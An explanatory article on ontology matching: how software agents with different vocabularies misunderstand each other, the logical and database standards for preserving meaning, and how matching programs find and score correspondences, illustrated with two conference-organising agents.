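# Ontology matching and AI agents that use different concepts

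## Ontologies, schemas and the ways two vocabularies can differ

In computer science, an ontology is a formal written description of a domain, a limited subject such as medicine or book publishing. It lists the kinds of things in the domain and the relations between them, and includes statements that partly define these terms. When people independently build databases, websites or software agents for the same subject, they choose different words for the same things, and sometimes the same word for different things. Ontology matching is the process of finding which terms in one ontology correspond to which terms in another. The resulting set of correspondences is called an alignment.

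Euzenat and Shvaiko (2007), in *Ontology Matching*, start with a web shop and a university library that both keep track of books, prices and authors. The shop sorts its books by commercial type and the library by literary type. The shop may list prices without tax and the library with it, and an author may be a full record in one system and a text string in the other. Before the library can order from the shop automatically, somebody has to work out that a *book* in the shop's ontology is a *volume* in the library's, and that the shop's price needs multiplying by a tax rate. Writing an ontology for each side does not remove this work. Euzenat and Shvaiko argue that ontologies by themselves only raise the problem "to a higher level", because different parties adopt different ontologies.

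### The parts of an ontology

A class, such as Paper or Person, stands for the set of all things of one kind. An individual is one particular thing, such as paper 17 or the person who wrote it. Properties link individuals to one another or to plain values. For example, hasDecision links a paper to a decision, and hasTitle links it to a string of text. An axiom is a statement that the ontology's author asserts as true, such as "every accepted paper is a paper". Programs called reasoners derive further statements from the axioms. A reasoner given that axiom and the fact that paper 17 is an accepted paper concludes that paper 17 is a paper.

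Many ontology authors write in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Logicians use a shorter notation, and five of its symbols cover most of what matching researchers need to write.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C ≡ D | C and D have exactly the same members | Article ≡ Paper |
| C ⊑ D | every member of C is a member of D | AcceptedPaper ⊑ Paper |
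| C ⊓ D | the things that belong to both C and D | Author ⊓ Reviewer: people who both write papers and review them |
| ∃p.C | the things that property p links to at least one member of C | ∃hasDecision.Acceptance: things with at least one decision that is an acceptance |
| ⊥ | the class with no members | Paper ⊓ Person ⊑ ⊥: nothing is both a paper and a person |

Two classes with no members in common, like Paper and Person in the last row, are disjoint. Some authors write this as Paper ⊥ Person.

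A schema is the structure of a database: its tables, columns and data types. Batini, Lenzerini and Navathe (1986), in *A Comparative Analysis of Methodologies for Database Schema Integration*, distinguish it from the stored values, which keep changing while the schema is supposed to stay fixed. A schema can require that a column named "decision" hold text and that every row have a paper number, but it usually doesn't define what counts as a decision. That knowledge is in the documentation, the programs that use the database, or the minds of the people who built it. An ontology expresses some of it as axioms that a reasoner can use. Schemas and ontologies differ in degree, and Euzenat and Shvaiko use "ontology" broadly enough to include database schemas at the less precise end. Even a rich ontology only narrows down the possible readings of its terms. For example, the axiom AcceptedPaper ⊑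 Paper states that every accepted paper is a paper, but it doesn't define what a paper is.

### Two agents and one conference

Suppose that two agents, programs that act on someone's behalf and exchange messages, help to organise an academic conference. Different companies built them. Agent A's ontology has a class AcceptedPaper. Agent B's has no such class, but it has the class Paper and a property hasDecision, and some decisions belong to its class Acceptance. Both agents can pick out the same papers, and a single statement connects the two ways of doing it:

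A:AcceptedPaper ≡ B:Paper ⊓ ∃B:hasDecision.B:Acceptance

The prefixes show which ontology each term belongs to. In words, A's accepted papers are exactly those of B's papers that have at least one acceptance among their decisions. This is a complex correspondence, meaning that at least one side is an expression built from several terms. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as its illustration. The initiative (OAEI) runs a yearly contest for matching programs. *Enhancing SPARQL Query Rewriting for Complex Ontology Alignments* describes the same pattern in an alignment between two published conference ontologies, ekaw and edas, which equates Accepted_Paper with a conference paper that has some acceptance as its decision. Complex correspondences are not rare. The reference set for three conference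 ontologies in OAEI's *Complex track* (2026) contains 78 simple correspondences and 79 complex ones.

Both agents also have a class Reviewer. In A's ontology, a Reviewer is anyone who writes a review, and there are 120 of them. In B's, a Reviewer is a member of the programme committee. There are 80 of those, all of them among A's 120; the other 40 are outside experts who reviewed a paper or two. When A asks B to "thank all reviewers", B messages its 80 Reviewers and reports that it has finished, but the 40 outside experts receive no thanks.

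B reports no error, because the word is in its vocabulary, the request is well formed, and everyone who got a message should have got one. The true relation is B:Reviewer ⊑ A:Reviewer, but both programs behaved as if it were ≡. Had A asked for a list of every AcceptedPaper instead, B would have found no such class and could have reported the failure. The reviewer request led to an undetected misunderstanding, in which sender and receiver interpret a message differently and neither notices. If B instead asked A to thank all reviewers, 40 additional people would be thanked, which does no harm, but a request to give all reviewers access to confidential submissions would also let those 40 people in, which would be a serious problem.

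### Kinds of difference

Batini and colleagues compared twelve methods for merging database schemas and divided the conflicts between schemas into naming conflicts and structural conflicts. Naming conflicts include synonyms, where two names refer to one concept, such as CLIENT in one schema and CUSTOMER in another. They also include homonyms, where one name refers to two concepts. In their example, EQUIPMENT means computers and copiers in one schema, and furniture and air conditioners in the other. They point out that a designer who can see both schemas can find homonyms by comparing the concepts that share a name, but needs outside information to find synonyms. For two agents in conversation, homonyms are harder to detect, because an unknown synonym interrupts the exchange, while agents using a homonym can continue without noticing that they mean different things.

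They also describe a kind of homonym that names the same concept in two databases but covers different members in each. STUDENT covers all students in a registrar's database, but only married students in the database for married-student housing. The two Reviewer classes differ in this way.

Structural differences come from how designers combine the available parts into a description. One schema may treat a publisher as an entity with a name and an address, while another makes it a text field on a book. One schema links employees to departments directly, while another links them through the projects they work on. Constraints can also differ. One schema allows each person a single marriage, while another allows several so as to keep a history. One lets a department exist without employees, while another deletes the department when its last employee is deleted. Euzenat and Noy (2009), in *Semantic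 Interoperability*, give a conference example in which a Session's location is a string and a SessionEvent's location is a Place. AcceptedPaper and its counterpart in B's ontology also differ structurally.

Euzenat and Shvaiko also include differences in what the two ontologies describe, and explain them with maps. Two maps that show different, partly overlapping regions differ in coverage. A map that shows individual buildings differs in granularity from one that shows the whole city as a dot. A political map and a geological map of the same area at the same scale differ in perspective.

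Conference ontologies vary in all of these respects. *VeeAlign* (2021), a paper on a neural matching program, counts 29 concepts in the smallest of seven such ontologies and 140 in the largest. We can't tell from these counts whether the small one leaves out parts of the domain or describes them more coarsely. The same paper gives 305 reference correspondences across the 21 pairs of ontologies, or about 15 per pair, so most concepts in a typical ontology have no simple counterpart in another. Granularity can also differ between records. In one of the contest tasks that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe, on how genes affect reactions to drugs, one record may name a gene and another a particular version of that gene. Perspective differs between A's and B's ontologies, since B's treats reviewing as an office that someone holds, while A's treats it as something that someone does, as the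 40 outside experts do without holding the office.

Intended use is harder to write down. Two ontologies can each have a class Author with the same members and the same axioms, where one organiser uses the list to print names in the programme and the other uses it to chase late manuscripts. People take such purposes into account when they interpret the word "authors". Euzenat and Shvaiko set this kind of difference aside as something computers could not handle, which was reasonable in 2007. Language models now infer a great deal from wording and context, but they still have to guess a purpose that nobody has stated in the message or the ontology.

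Finally, two systems can store the same facts but reach different conclusions and act differently because they apply different rules of inference. Suppose both agents have a record that paper 17 was accepted and no record of any decision on paper 18. Software that treats missing information as false, as database queries normally do, will list paper 18 among the papers that were not accepted. An OWL reasoner treats missing information as unknown, so it will not list paper 18. Extra axioms can have a similar effect. If A's ontology includes the axiom that every accepted paper has a registered author, A infers that paper 17 has one, even if no registration is on file. B doesn't have the axiom, so it sends the authors a reminder to register.

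### Scoring an alignment

To find out how well a matching program works, researchers compare its output with a reference alignment, one that people have made or checked. Precision is the share of the proposed correspondences that are right. Recall is the share of the right ones that the program found. Suppose the reference alignment has 10 correspondences and the program proposes 8, of which 6 are in the reference. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

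F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't get a high F1 by proposing every possible pair. With 50 classes on each side, proposing all 2,500 pairs would give a recall of 1 but a precision of 10/2,500, or 0.004. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.50, while F1 would be about 0.008.

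The contest's conference track uses the 21 pairs mentioned above, and its simplest baseline matches terms whose names are identical apart from capitalization. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that in 2025 this baseline had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.41, which gives an F1 of 0.53. So well over half of the correct correspondences join terms with different names, and about a quarter of the pairs with identical names are not in the reference alignment. Some of those pairs may not be homonyms, because curators had changed the reference alignment to remove some unwanted logical consequences. The program with the highest F1, ALIN, reached 0.65, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.68.

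These scores give every correspondence the same weight, so an error about Reviewer lowers a program's score as much as an error about a term that no message contains. The reference also depends on judgement, and the organisers keep a second version in which each correspondence is marked with the fraction of a group of people who agreed with it.

### From merged databases to language-model agents

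Early research on the problem focused on databases. By the 1980s large organisations had several of them and wanted a single view of their data. Batini and colleagues thought that resolving conflicts automatically was generally not feasible, and that designers and users had to settle them together. In the 1990s the problem moved to software agents. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) presented a message format and protocol for exchanging knowledge, part of an effort by the US defence research agency ARPA. KQML was independent of content syntax and ontology (Finin and Labrou, 1999), so it standardised the message format but not the meaning of the content. Another paper with the same title, by Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, illustrates the gap with a physicist and a car enthusiast who both speak English but understand different things by "velocity".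 The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, gave its own language, FIPA-ACL, a message field that names the ontology in use, and made the message structure a standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002). But FIPA based its model on the assumption that two agents who wish to converse already share an ontology. The field identifies the ontology a receiver needs, but is of little help if the receiver has a different one.

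The semantic web, a programme to publish data on the web in a form that machines can interpret, made a single shared ontology look unlikely. Euzenat and Noy told their students that it would consist of "many people's ontologies" and would be a mess, though a meaningful one. Researchers held the first two ontology matching contests in 2004 and merged them the following year. The 2025 round had 12 tracks and 20 systems. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025), in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, entered Agent-OM, a matcher built on large language models, for the first time. Multi-agent software had found only niche uses until language models revived it. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, call shared meaning a core problem of the early agent languages and complain that the new wave of agents draws little on that experience. Several of them work for Fetch.ai, which offers its own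 agent platform, so they have an interest in criticising other platforms. Still, current agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language, and their protocols standardise the message more than the meaning of its words, as KQML did.

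## What it means for a message to keep its meaning

Agent A wanted to thank 120 reviewers and agent B thanked 80, so the request did not keep its meaning. That judgment depends on a standard for keeping meaning, and researchers have used at least three. Under the reference standard, a message keeps its meaning if its terms refer to the same things for the receiver as for the sender. Under the inference standard, it does so if the receiver can draw the same conclusions from it as the sender can. Under the effect standard, it does so if the receiver gives the same answers or takes the same actions as the sender would have.

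A message can pass the test of having the same effect but fail the test of having the same reference. If A had asked whether the conference has at least 50 reviewers, both agents would have answered yes while counting different groups of people.

A translation can also preserve inferences while changing what the words refer to. Suppose each agent's ontology has just two axioms, Author ⊑ Person and Reviewer ⊑ Person, and a faulty translator swaps the words "author" and "reviewer" in every message. The axioms have the same form, so every conclusion that A can draw has a counterpart for B, and vice versa. But if A asks B to send instructions to the reviewers, B will send them to the authors.

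Suppose this year's keynote speakers happen to be last year's prize winners. "Keynote speaker" and "prize winner" then apply to the same people, but only the first term lets an agent infer that Lee will give a talk. Logicians say the terms have the same extension (the things they apply to) but different intensions (roughly, the rules that determine what they would apply to in other circumstances). Agents that have agreed on every case so far may still be using terms with different intensions.

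### Drawing the same conclusions

Logicians have stated the standard of inference exactly. Let T1 be A's theory, meaning all the statements in A's ontology and database, and let T2 be B's. The notation T1 ⊨ φ means that φ is true in every situation where all the statements in T1 are true. A translation τ turns each statement φ in A's vocabulary into a statement τ(φ) in B's.

- τ preserves consequence if T1 ⊨ φ implies T2 ⊨ τ(φ).
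- τ is faithful if T2 ⊨ τ(φ) implies T1 ⊨ φ.

B can draw all of A's conclusions if τ preserves consequence, and none that A would not draw if τ is faithful. Suppose both ontologies have the classes Reviewer and CommitteeMember, and τ leaves the names unchanged. A has the axiom CommitteeMember ⊑ Reviewer, because every committee member reviews. B has CommitteeMember ≡ Reviewer. B's axiom implies A's, so τ preserves consequence. It isn't faithful, because B can also conclude that every reviewer is a committee member. When A reports that Lee, an outside expert, is a reviewer, B infers that Lee is on the committee and sends Lee the confidential minutes.

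A's report about Lee added a premise, so a standard for messages has to cover what follows from premises as well as what follows from a theory alone. *Translations* (2017) separates translations that match theorems from those that match derivations, and calls the latter conservative. Jeřábek (2011), in *The ubiquity of conservative translations*, uses the same condition:

Γ ⊢₁ φ if and only if τ(Γ) ⊢₂ τ(φ)

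Γ is any set of premises, and ⊢ means that the conclusion follows from them by the logic's rules. The "only if" half alone would be useless, since a translator could satisfy it by translating every statement as "every paper is a paper".

Even the two-way condition turns out to be easy to meet. Jeřábek proved that almost any logic has a conservative translation into ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The logic needs only countably many statements, and each conclusion must depend on finitely many premises. The proof puts the source statements in a list and translates the nth one as

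βₙ = γₙ ∨ (pₙ ∧ δₙ)

where pₙ is a fresh variable. The formula γₙ is true when earlier statements already force the nth one, and δₙ is true when accepting the nth one would not force an earlier statement that is false. The translation thus copies the whole pattern of inference into the formulas, one statement at a time. It pays no attention to how a statement is built, so the translation of "Lee reviews and Kim reviews" need not contain the translations of its two halves, and its length can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the original. Nobody would call this understanding. Jeřábek suggests that the general notion of conservative translation may be too general, and for agents it needs at least two additions: τ should translate compound statements part by part, and its terms should refer to the right things.

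### Giving the same answers

Database researchers encountered the standard of effect when they had to move data between systems with different schemas. In *Data Exchange* (2005), Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues asked how the receiving system should answer queries when the data it received leave some facts unspecified.

Suppose A has a table Reviews(reviewer, paper) with one row, (Lee, 17). B's table Assignment has an extra column for the person who supervises the review. A rule connects them:

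Reviews(x, y) → ∃z Assignment(x, y, z)

In words, if x reviews y, then B's table has a row for x and y with some supervisor z. The rule doesn't identify the supervisor. B could satisfy it with the row (Lee, 17, Kim) or the row (Lee, 17, Osei), and could have further rows as well. Every database for B that satisfies the rule is a solution. *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange* (2011) gives the definition that Fagin and colleagues introduced for this setting: the certain answers to a query are those that hold in all solutions. For a query q and A's data I,

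certain(q, I) = the intersection of q(J) over all solutions J

"Who reviews paper 17?" has the certain answer Lee. "Does anyone supervise Lee's review?" has the certain answer yes, but "Who supervises it?" has no certain answer. *Inference-based semantics in Data Exchange* (2016) describes a more permissive convention that also reports "maybe" answers, which hold in at least one solution. Under that convention, Kim would be a "maybe" answer to the question of who supervises Lee's review.

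B can't go through infinitely many solutions, so Fagin and colleagues look for a universal solution, a most general one that contains no more than A's data and the rules require. Here it is the single row (Lee, 17, N), where N is a placeholder for an unknown person. For queries that only look for matching rows and combine conditions with "and" and "or", B can run the query on that one table and discard any answer that contains a placeholder. B has to give all the answers that A's data guarantee and no others, but it doesn't need to have A's idea of what a supervisor is.

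The same standard can expose disagreements between descriptions that look alike. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine large language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a decision tree. The leaves of a tree are conditions a lawyer could check, and its root is a yes-or-no legal consequence. The models chose their own wording and level of detail. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, then grouped the nodes that stood for the same legal concept, which is a small ontology matching task. For each pair of trees, Vernie and Grabmair took the deepest shared concepts as inputs, and a solver searched for every combination of inputs for which the two trees gave different verdicts.

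Their worked example is an invented rule about data retention. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis (b) and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, that the retention period has run out (p) and that the person has requested erasure (e), and leaves open whether one of them is enough. Two readings result:

f₁ = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)

f₂ = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

Every concept in the first tree has a counterpart in the second, so a matching program would report complete success. But the verdicts differ whenever b is true and exactly one of p and e is true. If a hospital's retention period for a patient's records has expired and the patient hasn't requested erasure, f₁ requires deletion, while f₂ lets the hospital keep the records.

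The real provisions gave similar results. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half gave the same verdict on every combination of inputs. The share of structure that two trees had in common was almost unrelated to the number of cases on which their verdicts differed (a rank correlation of 0.09). Even in the quarter of pairs with the most in common, 58% gave different verdicts on at least one combination of inputs.

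One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data but makes an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' trees classed such a system, marketed to police forces, as permitted because they treated law enforcement as an exception in itself. The other four classed it as prohibited because they also required that the police acquire the data lawfully. The European Commission's guidelines and civil-society groups also differ on how to interpret this clause, so more capable models would not necessarily agree.

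Vernie and Grabmair checked that the model's matching was repeatable but could not check that it was correct, and a wrong match could create or hide a disagreement. Two trees can also share an error. For a provision about unfair contract terms, the trees from GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both wrongly represented one sufficient condition as a definition. Despite this error, GLM-5.1's tree gave the correct verdict in the case examined.

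### When a record is missing

A missing record of a conflict of interest can do more harm than the missing decision on paper 18. Suppose A's database has a table of conflicts, but no row pairs reviewer Lee with paper 17. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) names the two ways to interpret this gap. Under the open world assumption, an agent accepts only what it can prove from the database, so it treats whether Lee has a conflict as unknown. Under the closed world assumption, an agent that fails to prove a positive fact accepts its negation, so it concludes that Lee has no conflict.

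If A treats the table as closed and B treats it as open, A will assign the paper to Lee and B will ask Lee first, which delays the assignment by a day. The result is worse if A treats the table as open, because half the reviewers have yet to declare their conflicts, and B receives it and treats it as closed. B may then assign the paper to the author's former supervisor. Both agents mean the same thing by "conflict", so the transfer passes the test of reference but fails on inference and effect.

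A could prevent this by also stating that its list of conflicts for paper 17 is complete. According to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of an AI textbook, the closed reading requires the agent's rules for a fact to cover all the cases in which that fact is true. An agent has to declare completeness separately for each table, since the same database may have a full list of papers and a partial list of conflicts.

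Reiter showed that the closed reading can also produce contradictions. Suppose a secretary has recorded that either Lee or Kim has a conflict, without knowing which. B can't prove that Lee has one, so it concludes that Lee has none. It concludes the same about Kim, and together the two conclusions contradict the secretary's note. Databases whose rules never have an "or" in their conclusions (Horn databases) don't have this problem.

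Certain answers have the same difficulty with questions about what is absent. Fagin and colleagues allow a solution to contain rows that A never sent. So even if B copies A's tables exactly, "which reviewers have no conflict with paper 17?" has no certain answer, because for every reviewer, some solution contains a row that gives them a conflict. Libkin proposed a closed-world version that allows only rows justified by the source data and the rules, which makes Lee a certain answer. Other questions remained hard, and *Querying Data Exchange Settings Beyond Positive Queries* (2023) reports that earlier proposals either gave counterintuitive answers or had answers that no algorithm could always compute. Its own semantics is computable for an important class of rules, but exact answers probably take a long time to compute in the worst case, so it also offers a fast approximation.

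### Merging two sets of rules

A result about the word "not" shows how two agents can pool their rules without contradiction and still fail to settle such differences.

Classical logic, which OWL reasoners use, treats every statement as true or false. Intuitionistic logic accepts a statement only when there is a proof of it. It therefore doesn't accept "P or not P" as a general law or allow the step from "not not P" to P. An auditing agent might reason this way, because showing that an author can't have gone unnotified is different from having a record of the notification.

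Write ¬c for classical negation and ¬i for intuitionistic negation. Both obey the rule that if a and b together lead to a contradiction, then not-b follows from a. Both also make b and not-b contradictory. Put them in one language, with each rule free to apply to any statement:

1. ¬c b and b are contradictory, so by the intuitionistic rule ¬i b follows from ¬c b.
2. ¬i b and b are contradictory, so by the classical rule ¬c b follows from ¬i b.

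The two negations are now equivalent. Since "b or ¬c b" is a law of classical logic, the auditing agent also gets "b or ¬i b" and loses the caution its rules were meant to give it. Karl Popper noticed this in the 1940s and wrote that classical negation "absorbs or assimilates its weaker kin". Binder and Piecha (2017), in *Popper's Notion of Duality and His Theory of Negations*, give the full proof. They also show that the same happens to any two operators if each one's rules determine it completely and one set of rules implies the other. Schechter (2011), in *Juxtaposition*, credits Harris with a closely related result in 1982 and traces the earliest collapse theorems to Carnap in 1943.

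So a program that pools two agents' rules may change what one of them means by a word. Because the merged system is consistent, a check for contradictions won't detect the change. Ontology researchers call the new conclusions in the cautious agent's own vocabulary a conservativity violation.

The collapse depends on applying each agent's rules inside the other's reasoning. In step 1, the program assumes b, uses a classical rule to reach a contradiction, and then applies the intuitionistic rule to that argument. Schechter shows that if we forbid this mixing, both logics can share one language, and neither gains new conclusions in its own vocabulary. Okada (2024), in *Some Remarks on the Collapse Issues of Merging Different Logics*, blocks the proof similarly, by marking which steps belong to a classical context and which to an intuitionistic one.

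Under Schechter's restriction, even two copies of classical logic remain distinct, and ¬₂p does not follow from ¬₁p. Two agents with identical rules for "not" therefore don't automatically mean the same thing by it. But if we add just one seemingly harmless rule, that one agent's "if … then" statements are interchangeable with the other's, every other connective also becomes equivalent to its counterpart.

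### Keeping the logics apart

Instead of pooling their rules, agents can each keep their own and translate between them. *From translations to non-collapsing logic combinations* (Rasga and Sernadas, 2025) builds combined logics this way. One of its examples uses Gödel's translation from classical into intuitionistic logic, which replaces a simple statement p with ¬¬p and "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B". The classical agent's law "p or not p" then becomes a statement that "p" and "not p" can't both be ruled out. The intuitionistic agent can prove this without changing the meaning of its own "or". It couldn't prove the law if "or" were translated as "or".

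The double negation on simple statements matters because messages carry premises. Without it, the two logics would still agree on theorems, but the classical agent could infer p from the premise ¬¬p and the intuitionistic agent could not. For one class of translations, *Unifying Conservation as Translation for General Calculi* (2026) gives a test that checks each source rule separately. A translation passes if no translated rule lets the target system prove anything it couldn't already prove.

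Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed a general framework for such translations, the theory of institutions. An institution is a logic described by its vocabularies, its sentences, its models (the situations that the sentences can describe) and a relation that determines which sentences are true in which models. Truth must also survive a mere change of notation. *Ontohub* (2016), which describes a repository for ontologies in different logics, uses institutions to give its links a precise meaning. One kind of link, a comorphism, translates sentences forwards by a map τ and models backwards by a map β, subject to the condition

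M′ ⊨ τ(φ) if and only if β(M′) ⊨ φ

A target situation M′ makes the translated sentence true exactly when the corresponding source situation, β(M′), makes the original true. τ therefore preserves consequence. Suppose φ follows from Γ in the source logic, and the translations of Γ are true in some target situation M′. Then Γ is true in β(M′), so φ is true there too, and τ(φ) is true in M′. If every source situation is β(M′) for some M′, then τ is also faithful, because any source situation that makes Γ true and φ false has a counterpart in the target that does the same for their translations. Some links lose information. *Ontohub* gives the example of a projection from first-order logic to propositional logic, which drops every predicate that applies to things. Under this projection, "Lee reviews paper 17" has no counterpart in propositional logic.

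*The Distributed Ontology Language (DOL)* (2012) presents a language that puts this into practice. Each module stays in its own language, such as OWL or the more expressive Common Logic, and a level above the modules holds the links between them. Ontology authors have to name every logic and translation they use. For example, the OWL axiom AcceptedPaper ⊑ Paper would enter a first-order module as ∀x (AcceptedPaper(x) → Paper(x)). The rules of one module never operate on the untranslated sentences of another, so the collapse proof can't start. DOL does not find the links, and an author who wrongly declares A:Reviewer equivalent to B:Reviewer gets an error message only if the mistake contradicts something else.

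### Is there a fact about reference?

W. V. Quine held that classical and intuitionistic logicians don't really contradict each other, because they mean different things by "not". Rasga and Sernadas start from that view. Timothy Williamson has used the collapse result to argue that the two sides can't both be right, but Schechter's restricted systems weaken his argument. Quine's doubts about meaning extended beyond logic. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist with no dictionary or interpreter who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past.

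1. The linguist's only evidence is behaviour, that is, which sentences the speaker accepts or rejects in which observable circumstances.
2. This evidence bears on whole sentences. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing can't tell them apart.
3. To translate single words, the linguist must also decide how the language expresses "same", "another" and the plural, and can adjust these decisions together. If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, then the phrase that seemed to mean "is the same as" can mean "belongs to the same animal as", and the speaker's answers still fit.
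4. Several incompatible translation manuals therefore fit everything the speaker does or would do.
5. Nothing except behaviour could make one manual correct.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right. Most of the dispute has been over premise 5. Noam Chomsky objected that theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, and nobody infers from this that physics has no facts. Quine replied that even all the physical facts together would not determine which translation is right. Philosophers who think that words get their reference from causal links to things, such as the form on which Lee registered, also reject the premise.

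Because A is software, we can read its axioms as well as its conversation, but axioms are also sentences, so the same argument applies to them. If everyone at the conference has their own badge, we can interpret A's names as referring to the badges instead of the people. We can then interpret "x reviews y" as "x is the badge of someone who reviews y", and change every other term to match. Each statement keeps its truth value, and each inference remains valid. Quine later used such one-to-one replacements to argue that reference is relative to a choice of translation.

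Reference is therefore the most vulnerable of the three standards. We can still check whether a translation preserves inferences, although more than one may pass, as the swap of authors and reviewers did. Quine also argued that the translation of whole theoretical sentences is indeterminate, because rival theories can fit all possible evidence. If he is right, acceptable translation manuals could translate one sentence into sentences with different consequences, and the standard of inference would be vulnerable too. The standard of effect is safer because Quine's argument starts from observable behaviour, and the thank-you notes reach the same desks whether A's records are about people or their badges.

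Donald Davidson's principle of charity partly answers this problem. Speakers accept a sentence because of what it means and what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither cannot infer either one from the acceptance alone. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings, and choose the meanings that make them so. This rules out many translation manuals that would fit isolated sentences, but it does not single out one. Davidson accepted the remaining indeterminacy and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

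Interpreting A charitably would not at first have shown B that they meant different things by "reviewer". Most of what A might say about reviewers, such as that they read papers and write reports, is as true of the 80 committee members as of all 120 reviewers. But if A says "We have 120 reviewers", B must suppose either that A has miscounted by 40 or that "reviewer" does not mean "committee member". The principle of charity gives B reason to prefer the second explanation.

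## Correspondences and how they are found

A's class Reviewer contains everyone in B's class Reviewer, plus 40 outside experts. To record this, a correspondence has to state how two terms are related as well as which terms they are. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, give the usual form, a tuple of four parts:

⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩

The terms e₁ and e₂ come from the two ontologies, r is the relation between them, and c is the matching program's confidence, usually a number from 0 to 1. For the two Reviewer classes, the correct tuple is ⟨A:Reviewer, B:Reviewer, ⊒, 1⟩, where ⊒ means that every member of the second class also belongs to the first. Most matching programs look only for equivalence, so they would either mark the pair as equivalent (≡) or leave it out.

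Each program scores confidence on its own scale, and we can't read the score as the probability that a correspondence is right. In one task of the 2025 OAEI contest, on ontologies about reusing materials, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues found that the program Matcha gave its highest confidence only to correspondences that were wrong. Another program, LogMap, gave several correspondences its lowest confidence, 0.5, and most of those were right.

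### From names to an alignment

A matching program usually starts by normalising names, because ontology authors write the same name in many ways. For example, one conference ontology has a property called hasLastName, and another has one called "has the last name". The program puts names in lower case, splits compounds such as AcceptedPaper into words, and may reduce words to their stems, so that "accepted" and "acceptance" both become "accept".

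The program then picks candidates, the pairs it will examine more closely. The contest's Anatomy task matches an ontology of mouse anatomy with 2,744 classes to one of human anatomy with 3,304. There are about nine million possible pairs, of which 1,516 are in the reference alignment. A test that wrongly accepted one pair in a thousand would add some 9,000 false correspondences. To pick candidates, some programs look for shared words. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each name so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, passes only the five nearest classes to a language model.

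Next comes scoring, which can use three kinds of evidence:

- Wording: how similar the names and synonyms are.
- Structure: whether the two classes have similar parent classes, properties or neighbours.
- Shared instances: how many individuals belong to both classes, divided by the number that belong to either. A's and B's Reviewer classes share 80 of 120 people, so they score 0.67.

The program selects a set of correspondences from the scored pairs. Some programs then run a reasoner to check that the set doesn't contradict the two ontologies.

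In practice, matching depends mostly on wording. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues tried LogMap on records about genes and drug reactions. The records had no labels, only links to a gene, a drug and a symptom, and LogMap matched none of them. Once labels were added, LogMap did find matches, and changing the links then made no difference.

### A small example

Suppose a program compares three classes from A's ontology with three from B's, using only the class names. It scores each pair by dividing the number of word stems the two names share by the total number of distinct stems in both names.

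| | B:Paper | B:Acceptance | B:Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:Paper | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A:AcceptedPaper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A:Reviewer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the program keeps every pair that scores at least 0.5, it proposes four equivalences, and only Paper ≡ Paper is right. Under one-to-one selection, each class may have at most one partner. The program considers the pairs from highest score to lowest and skips any pair that contains a class it has already matched. It accepts Paper–Paper and Reviewer–Reviewer, then skips AcceptedPaper–Paper because Paper is already matched. It still accepts AcceptedPaper–Acceptance because neither class has a partner, so it now proposes three equivalences.

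The dropped equivalence was false, although A's accepted papers are among B's papers. AcceptedPaper–Acceptance is a worse mistake, because it equates papers with decisions. Comparing shared instances would remove it, because no paper is also a decision, so the pair scores 0 on instances and the average of its two scores is 0.25. A reasoner would also detect the mistake if B's ontology states that papers and decisions are disjoint. But the reviewer pair averages 0.83 and causes no contradiction, so none of these steps removes the error that left 40 people without thanks. The program also misses the complex correspondence for AcceptedPaper, because it only compares single terms.

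Rovai (2026), in *Open Ontologies*, measured the effect of one-to-one selection on the Anatomy task. Rovai's program computes six similarity scores for each pair, for labels, properties, parent classes, instances, logical restrictions and neighbouring classes, and adds them up with weights:

score(a, b) = w₁s₁(a, b) + … + w₆s₆(a, b)

It then selects a stable one-to-one matching, meaning that no two classes would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners.

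An early version of the program proposed 12,557 correspondences and had an F1 of 0.182. The final version proposed 1,154 and reached 0.832. Rovai attributes the whole gain to one-to-one selection, but the final version also had a stricter filter on labels and a penalty for pairs supported only by their labels. In a fairer comparison, with those two changes in place throughout, the one-to-one rule raises F1 from 0.728 to about 0.831, which is still a large effect for a simple rule. The rule removed about 440 proposals, of which only about 20 were correct, judging by the reported precision and recall.

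Changing the weights made almost no difference to F1, which stayed between 0.830 and 0.834 across five very different settings, including one that ignored structure and one that gave labels no weight. This is because most Anatomy classes have no instances, properties or restrictions to compare, so for those classes five of the six scores are zero whatever their weights, and the program falls back on labels. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cut F1 to 0.717, so the threshold mattered about as much as the one-to-one rule.

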